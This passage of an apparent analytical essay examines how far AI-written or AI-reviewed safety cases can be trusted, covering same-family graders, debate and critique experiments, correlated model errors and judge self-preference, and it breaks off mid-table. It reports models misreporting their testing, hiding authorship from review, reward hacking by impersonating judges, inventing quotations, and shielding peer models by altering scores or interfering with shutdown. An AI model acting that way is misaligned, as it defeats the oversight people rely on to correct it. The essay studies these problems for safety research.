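The disclosure also bears on Claim 3 of the same model's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which is that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the alignment assessment. A model with permission to edit evaluation software has one more way to try. The report's contents list two kinds of support for the claim: the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and evidence about test awareness and realism. Limited reliability is evidence against an elaborate plot, but a one-line change that skips some files is not a complex task. To show that Claim 3 holds despite such changes, Anthropic would need evidence that people had reviewed the model's edits, or that the tests give the same results without them.

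Anthropic has continued to use models in this way. Its examples of useful internal work by Mythos 5 include translating the prompts for safety evaluations and making an evaluation system more robust after a single request. The same card also lists failures. The model said it had tested some work end to end when it had not, concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem, and tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the model fails, but all three failures would be serious in a model that maintains safety tests.

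A company can limit the damage by keeping a fixed set of transcripts in which people have confirmed sabotage, storing them where the model can't access them, and running the checker on them before and after every change. If the old version catches the sabotage in 48 of 50 transcripts and the new version catches it in 31, an engineer should find out why before anyone uses the results.

### Graders from the same family

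Models also grade a large share of the tests. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions, more than people could read for every release, and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 were largely from its own family, so their agreement that its behaviour is fine may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. The critique concludes that some of the system card's verdicts are more confident than the methods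 justify, but it does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

The objection is stronger against using the scores as absolute rates than against using them to compare models. Suppose an old model misleads users in 4% of sessions and a new one in 2%, and the grader misses half the cases for both. The measured rates are then 2% and 1%. They correctly show that the new model misleads users half as often, but each is half the true rate, and a safety case usually needs the absolute rate. Even the comparison is wrong if the new model misbehaves in ways that the grader is less likely to recognise.

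Anthropic has some protection against this. The Opus 4.8 card includes a test of self-preference, which can reveal favouritism towards Claude models but not a blind spot they share. Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested the model, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. With little extra effort, Anthropic could have people and another developer's model grade a few hundred of the same sessions, chosen at random, then publish how often they disagree with the Claude grader.

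### Human reviewers of the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic has also used human reviewers. It asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside evaluation group, to review its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage by models such as Claude Opus 4. Both could read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the removals were appropriate. This check is important because public readers can't tell whether a passage was removed to protect a trade secret or to hide a weak argument.

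The pilot described the state of risk in early summer 2025, using evidence up to 20 August, when Anthropic completed the main draft. Opus 4 was already on the market, so the review didn't delay its launch. Anthropic then edited the text in response to the reviews and in coordination with both groups. The edits mostly clarified the situation at the time described and did not introduce new safeguards. The human and model reviews both dealt with the document rather than the model it described.

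The table compares the three reviews. Its last two rows are inferences from how Anthropic set them up, not results.

| | Mythos Preview on Opus 4.7 | Stress-Testing Team on the pilot | METR on the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Near-final alignment section and relevant Slack discussions | Draft report, including passages removed from the public version | The same draft and removed passages |
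| Independence | Anthropic trained the model and wrote the request | Employees of Anthropic | Outside organisation that relies on Anthropic for access |
| Best placed to catch | Concerns that staff discussed but the draft left out or softened | Weak reasoning, and statements that don't match how the company works | Weak reasoning, unjustified removals and assumptions that people at Anthropic share |
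| Likely to miss | Problems that nobody had discussed | Assumptions common throughout the company | Facts that Anthropic did not provide |

Mythos could compare the official wording with what researchers had said to one another, which gave it one advantage over an outsider who sees only the report. METR's advantage is that it can refuse to endorse a conclusion, and Anthropic can't retrain it or rewrite the question until it gets an answer it prefers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did that with Mythos, but readers have to rely on the company's account.

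Outside reviewers can see more of the same material if the company gives them access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they urged the company to keep that promise in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. The three feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors can see. With access like an employee's, METR could compare a draft with the internal discussions, as Mythos did, and then question the people who wrote both.

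## Whether debate and machine critique help a human judge

A model too unreliable to write a safety argument may still be useful for criticising one. Suppose a critic points out that M's log contains 10,400 test runs but the report includes 10,000. A reviewer might have needed days to notice this but can check it in a minute, and loses only that minute if the critic is wrong. This works only when a flaw is easy to check once someone has pointed it out. A critic can just as easily object that M may have recognised the tests, but checking that could take months of research.

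Several rounds of argument can sometimes turn a hard question into an easy one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined case in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

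### Advisers, critics and debaters

Researchers have studied four ways for models to advise a judge who knows less than they do.

| Method | What the models do | What the judge must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser ("consultancy") | One model argues for an answer, which may be wrong | Resist a persuasive case that nobody opposes |
| Critique | One model answers, and another points out any flaws | Confirm a real flaw and reject an invented one |
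| Debate | Two models argue against each other over several rounds | Tell who is right about the narrow point they end on |
| Prover-estimator debate | One model splits a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true | Answer the smallest questions correctly |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Two models argue, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy. In the recursive version, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims, argue about only one of them, and repeat this until they reach a question the judge can answer.

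In theory, debate can take very little of a judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that a few human judgements can suffice even for complex tasks. But people make mistakes in the checks they do carry out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 20% and 5%, a false claim survives one round at most 25% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 2% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

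### False arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters revealed the main theoretical problem with debate. Beth Barnes reported in a 2020 post, which BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* reproduces as audio, that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a dishonest debater can beat an honest one who knows the claim is false. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that some range must contain one but can't tell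 which, and loses if it disputes the claim about the wrong range.

The same thing could happen in the case for M. Suppose a drafter supports the claim "M's code contains no planted flaw" with 1,000 smaller claims, one for each module. The critic knows from a data leak that a flaw exists, but not where it is. If the critic has to dispute a single module, it will probably choose a clean one, and the judge will side with the drafter.

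One remedy is to make the drafter write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long for even an AI to produce. Researchers wanted to follow a single branch of the argument to avoid this problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol removes the need to locate the flaw. It works as follows:

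1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
4. The prover picks a smaller claim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining question.

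The prover earns a reward for finding a real error in the estimates and loses by the same rule if it gets the direction wrong. In the last round, the reward is

reward = direction × (human answer − estimate),

where the human answer is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the direction is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

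For example, suppose the prover splits the claim about M's code into all 1,000 modules at once. The estimator is sure that exactly one module contains a flaw, so it gives each a 99.9% chance of being clean and the overall claim no chance of being true. Whichever module the prover picks is almost certainly clean, so the prover earns only 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 for its false argument, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw.

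The drawback is that an honest prover may do no better. If all 1,000 modules are clean, a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities, and the prover can again show an error of only 0.001. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects both arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. For M's safety, ρ would be 2 if the conclusion required both Claim A and Claim B, and 1 if either was enough, because both would then have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

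A typical safety argument does badly by this measure. If the top claim needs all of 30 smaller claims, ρ is 30, by the same arithmetic as the cautious rule that adds up the doubts. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. For d = 2, that minimum is 1/8 if ρ is 2 but 1/27,000 if ρ is 30. A reward that small would give training very little to learn from. The protocol works best for arguments with several lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own, which engineers already prefer for other reasons.

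The proof also allows only a few smaller claims at a time. Its bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, or about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

Instability can make the protocol reject a true argument, but it doesn't help a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to others. In July 2026, a new version of their paper corrected an error in the main theorem. Three researchers had found and fixed the error before joining as co-authors.

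### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story that only the debaters could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

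Much of this benefit may have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not see. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A safety reviewer's situation falls between these two. The company may hand over all 400 supporting documents, but nobody has time to read them, so a debater who finds the right page would help.

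The comparison with a single adviser also somewhat favoured debate, because experimenters often told the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' study to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

Other researchers tested machine critiques without a debate. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticise code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs that people had inserted than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task. Some contractors lacked the necessary knowledge,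 so the study did not compare the models with the best human reviewers. The models also sometimes invented problems.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with a fairer version of the single adviser. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was right. In the single-adviser version, the first model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

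The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with a single adviser. The score is the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
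| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, judges mostly improved by accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is what a safety reviewer needs most.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that two conditions explain the difference. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that included its own check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairings.

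Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts in the three pairings where debate helped. A company reviewing the case for M could therefore start with one independent critique, which takes much less work than a debate. Before doing so, it should test the critic and the reviewers on cases with known answers, to see whether the critiques give the reviewers information they lack.

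### Critics that learn to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to win debates, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers and the judge didn't, so they could see when the model was fooling it.

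Without a critic, the model soon learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its answers. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also had to play a critic against itself, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy was modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

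The critic also learned bad habits. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem. Instructions to be an honest broker made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking.

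A rebuttal helped the weakened judge but not the standard one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that later rounds add little when the judge can check a critique. It also suggests that later rounds are worth having when the critic might bluff and the judge can't tell. A reviewer who lacks time to check each objection to M's case should at least let the safety team respond to the objections.

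*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the models cooperate instead, by working out exactly where they disagree and giving the judge a simpler question. It reports that this particularly suits judges much weaker than their advisers. For M, a drafter and a critic might agree that their disagreement depends on whether the test tasks looked different from real ones, and the company could then measure that.

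### Debates with human judges

Two large experiments from October 2026 used human judges. Carro and colleagues asked 507 participants to choose between a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

Before the debate, 41.3% of participants chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. With a single adviser, the share fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the 95% confidence interval for the debate group's advantage in final accuracy runs from about −6 to +24 points. The debates corrected people's beliefs, but this comparison doesn't establish that they ended up more accurate than people with a single adviser.

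Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve on their separate answers. People who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that a method that helps human judges will also help a cheap model used in their place.

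*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters could win by rhetoric. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study included only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks may be smaller.

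Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using the tricks. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Spotting a trick may protect people, or people may more readily notice tricks on a side they already doubt.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may be due to the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

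### How much this resembles a safety argument

The positive results come mainly from questions with a known answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or who the culprit is in a detective story. Debaters arguing about how much risk from M the company should accept, or what M does when nobody is testing it, have no such answer to point to.

Still, much of the work on a safety case consists of smaller questions that have answers, such as whether the company tested this version or whether the log matches the report. Critics should help most with these, since a reviewer can look up the answer. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) comes closer to the harder questions. It describes an AI critic of plans for behavioural experiments, a job much like criticising the design of M's tests. Nine of 11 participants found it at least moderately useful, and seven thought that many or most of its objections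 identified genuine problems. But participants often changed the critic's severity ratings. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether the experiments improved.

Even if the judge is good, a critic may share the drafter's errors, and debate alone does not solve the problem of evidence that looks independent but shares a flaw.

### A safety case that relies on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at AISI, sets out what a developer would have to show if debate training were the main reason to trust a model. It considers an AI research agent that works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It continues debate training while the agent is in use.

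The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | Planned support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that such play is feasible, and signs that training has levelled off | A way to show that the agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that would win |
| An agent that plays this well is mostly honest | A proof about the debate protocol, and trials of human judges | Evidence that the questions are stable and that judges' systematic errors are small |
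| The agent will stay that honest in use | Continued training | Evidence that the company has set up the training properly |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | The estimate itself, and evidence that separate runs can't coordinate |

The gap in the first row is called exploration hacking. An agent might know of a counterargument that would expose its own sabotage but never use it. Training can't reward a move the agent never makes, so its performance could level off and look optimal. The researchers suggest several tests but say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

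The fourth claim also needs more than an average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes five bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain at least five. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could act perfectly in four runs and take five bad actions in the next. The average would still be one bad action per run, but one run in five would contain enough for sabotage. In the sketch, the company would use a paper only if it passed several debates, which gives some protection against this.

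The researchers don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument this way, and they limit the sketch to settings where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Newer work supports parts of it. Kenton and colleagues showed that debate training can keep a weak judge reliable in mathematics, but they don't know whether this carries over to tasks without checkable answers. Liu and colleagues' results, however, weaken the assumption that human judges make only small systematic errors.

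Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases start too late. The sketch partly addresses this, because its main evidence is how the company trains the agent, and that training continues while the agent is in use.

### Understanding that comes from writing

In all these methods, a judge accepts or rejects the safety case. Bloomfield thinks writing the case is also how people come to understand the system well enough to decide about it. British nuclear safety principles likewise describe safety cases as a way to show understanding.

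Bloomfield distinguishes two kinds of struggle in writing a safety case. The first is working out how the system behaves, what the model of it leaves out and where its assumptions stop holding, and good cases come from this effort. The second is formatting, cross-referencing and finding documents, which hinders the work. A company that sees the safety case only as a document will automate both instead of just the second.

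An engineer who has to explain in writing why 10,000 clean tasks support Claim A will probably ask what the tasks looked like to M, but one who reads a fluent paragraph making the same point may not. Even if the two documents were identical, only the engineer who wrote the explanation would be ready when M does something unexpected.

The two kinds of struggle are sometimes hard to separate. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to sudden insights, and that a claim that is hard to translate into logic may deserve more attention. If a model clarifies a vague claim without flagging the change, nobody finds out that the team never agreed on what the claim meant.

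Bloomfield also warns that models are articulate and persuasive, which may lead people to scrutinise their work less, and that they produce so much that they can swamp reviewers. These warnings came from experience, and the later experiments support them. In Kenton and colleagues' trials, extra length helped the critic win against an AI judge. Among Liu and colleagues' human judges, extra length had the largest estimated effect of the four tricks, though none was significant on its own.

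Bloomfield suggests that a model could join engineers as a colleague in the search for defeaters. But any trial of such a tool should measure what the engineers understand afterwards as well as the quality of the document.

### Over-reliance, and tools that make people think

People over-rely on a model when they accept its mistakes, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured this on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, and so needed their help, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

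Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the model's answers, avoided this pattern. But the figures imply that these people scored about 8 points lower than people with no help on questions the model got right. Hiding the model's answer prevents people from copying it, even when it is correct.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple oversight methods with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. They also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and found that the people in those studies had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method with simply accepting the model's answer. If a model judges 95% of support links correctly and people using it judge 93% correctly, the human review is making the results worse.

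Cognitive forcing functions are design features meant to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several in AI-assisted writing, where some of the plans and drafts contained errors. Rates of over-reliance differed significantly between some designs but not all, so a company can't assume that any added step will work. The study also measured under-reliance, which matters because a tool that made people doubt everything would be useless even if it caught every error.

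Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before they decide. Similar checklists have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The first group may just have been better at the task, so someone should test whether telling people to focus on physical evidence makes them more accurate.

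For the case about M, once the reviewers had searched for flaws themselves, the critic could give them a few short objections, each with a pointer to the passage or log that would confirm it. The reviewers could then record what they found there. The company could also include some objections it knows to be false, and if reviewers accept those as readily as the real ones, they have stopped checking.

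## Shared errors and favouritism among related models

A model that criticises a safety case may lack independence because it makes the same mistakes as the drafter or the subject model, or because it favours them. Suppose the tasks used to test the subject model all look like tests. One critic might miss this problem because its training left it with the same blind spot as the drafter. Another might notice the problem but call it minor because a related model wrote the tasks. Concealing who wrote the case might reduce the favouritism, but it can't help a critic that misses the problem.

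### The cost of shared mistakes

Suppose one checker misses a share a of the flaws in a safety case and another misses a share b. If their misses are independent, both miss a share ab. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the share is larger:

P(both miss) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. Each miss is a yes-or-no outcome with standard deviation √(a(1 − a)) or √(b(1 − b)), so the added term is the covariance of the two.

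If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss 4% of flaws. If r is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so the second checker catches only 40% of what the first one missed, down from 80%.

The same correlation makes capture-recapture unreliable, which Bloomfield tried using to estimate how many defeaters two models had both missed. Suppose a case has 100 flaws and each model finds 80.

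| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on both lists | 64 | 72 |
| Different flaws found | 96 | 88 |
| Estimated total | 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 | 80 × 80 / 72 ≈ 89 |
| Estimated flaws left | 4 | 1 |
| Actual flaws left | 4 | 12 |

The more alike the two models are, the more complete their search appears.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Shared errors still matter when one model criticises a safety argument drafted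 by another, because if both reach the same wrong conclusion, there is no disagreement for anyone to notice.

After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. The regression for the first leaderboard also implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models. Checking developers' names can also miss models that make similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

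Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the more capable of the 130 models they studied made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. Their measure, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Most of the models were from 2024, and the study didn't establish why the errors converge.

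Two papers published in 2026 also found that different models often make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but the gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the human range comes from older work and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

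Adding more models helps less than the correlation between pairs would suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all the models in a group were wrong on the same question. On one mix of benchmarks, where the average correlation between pairs was 0.46, a standard statistical model predicted this would happen on 0.1% of questions, but it happened on 3.3%. According to the paper, this comparison overstates the gap, and some of those questions may have a wrong answer key. But a gap remained when the group had only one model from each provider. A company that uses pairwise correlations to estimate the risk of a flaw getting past five critics will probably underestimate it.

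### Judges that prefer their own answers

Favouritism is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be right that it is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate favouritism from accurate judgement, for example by using tasks with checkable answers. It also cites work linking self-preference to how predictable a judge finds a text, which would allow a judge to favour its own writing without recognising it as its own.

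*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures this favouritism by comparing where a judge ranks its own medical answer with where outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so there is little reason to expect that hiding names would remove it. Removing the scoring rubric did not reduce the bias.

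Models may favour answers from related models as well as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. All of them favoured their own answers, and nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen models showed signs of a preference within the family.

Some of this favouritism may come from shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even when the analysis adjusted for those models' accuracy.

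A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it accepts any mistake it would have made itself. In Kim and colleagues' study, too, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. A critic of the case for M could therefore be too lenient without any favouritism towards M. Instructing the critic to be impartial would not help, because it would already judge itself impartial.

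### Anthropic's test of its own graders

Anthropic often uses Claude models to grade other Claude models, so it tests whether they are biased towards Claude. In the test described in the Mythos Preview card, a small Claude model produced transcripts, some of which included unacceptable behaviour such as misleading a user. Anthropic told a grader either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another frontier model had, and asked it to rate the safety of the behaviour on a ten-point scale. The bias is the difference between the scores under the two labels.

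Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed a bias in three of the four versions of the test. The bias was below 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It was below 0.1 points and not statistically significant for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though it was only 0.1 points.

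A grader could produce an average difference of 0.1 points by adding 0.1 to every score, which would hardly matter, or by adding two points to one transcript in twenty and nothing to the rest. In a test of M, those two points could keep a transcript containing sabotage from reaching a human reviewer. Anthropic could publish the largest differences alongside the average.

The test also changes only the label. All the transcripts came from one small model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work. But if the medical results carry over, most of the bias has little to do with labels, and this test would not detect it. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges that a model may receive favourable scores because it reasons like its grader. It doesn't consider this a large effect, and cites an earlier self-preference test on Claude graders. If that test also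 varied only the label, it would not have measured this effect.

A better test would compare Claude graders with human graders on transcripts drawn half from Claude and half from other developers' models. This would reveal any extra leniency the Claude graders show towards Claude's transcripts, whether it comes from the label, the style or shared mistakes.

### Models that protect other models

A model might also shield another on purpose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model an ordinary task and information about its past dealings with another model, but no instruction to protect that model. All eight did so anyway in at least some tests, for example by introducing errors into their answers or interfering with a shutdown. They did this more for models that had cooperated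 with them, and the rate reached 99% in the most extreme case.

In some of the tests, models had to grade a peer, much as a critic would. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), they sometimes pretended to grade it accurately when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

These situations were artificial, so a maximum of 99% is weak evidence of how often a critic would do this in a real review. But the finding weakens any test that plants flaws for critics to find, because a critic that reports flaws honestly when it recognises a test may hide them in a real review. Similarly, M may behave well only when it recognises a test.

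A company could remove some of the temptation by not telling the critic about its past dealings with M or what will happen to M if the case fails. Some would remain, because the critic has to read a document about whether M is safe to use and can easily guess what a negative verdict would mean.

### A panel of fifty experts from one model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues propose that language models supply the probabilities for a safety case. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel had 50 "experts", all of them copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It worked as follows:

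1. Each copy receives one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and estimates the probability of an event.
2. The program collects the answers. If their standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, it stops.
3. Otherwise it shows every copy the statistics and the individual answers, and asks again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

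The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to a published safety case would hold up. The case argues that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The panel gave 67% to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten reruns, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues regard this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose answers vary more. But the spread measures only how repeatable the estimates are, so it would not reveal a consistent tendency by GPT-4o-mini to underestimate scheming.

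How many independent opinions does such a panel contain? If n answers have errors with the same variance and every pair has correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With a positive r, this number can never exceed 1/r, however large the panel.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured r for rough numerical estimates by small models and found 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. Nobody has published r for the Delphi panel, but the table shows what 50 opinions would be worth at several measured values of r.

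| Where the correlation comes from | r | Independent opinions in a panel of 50 |
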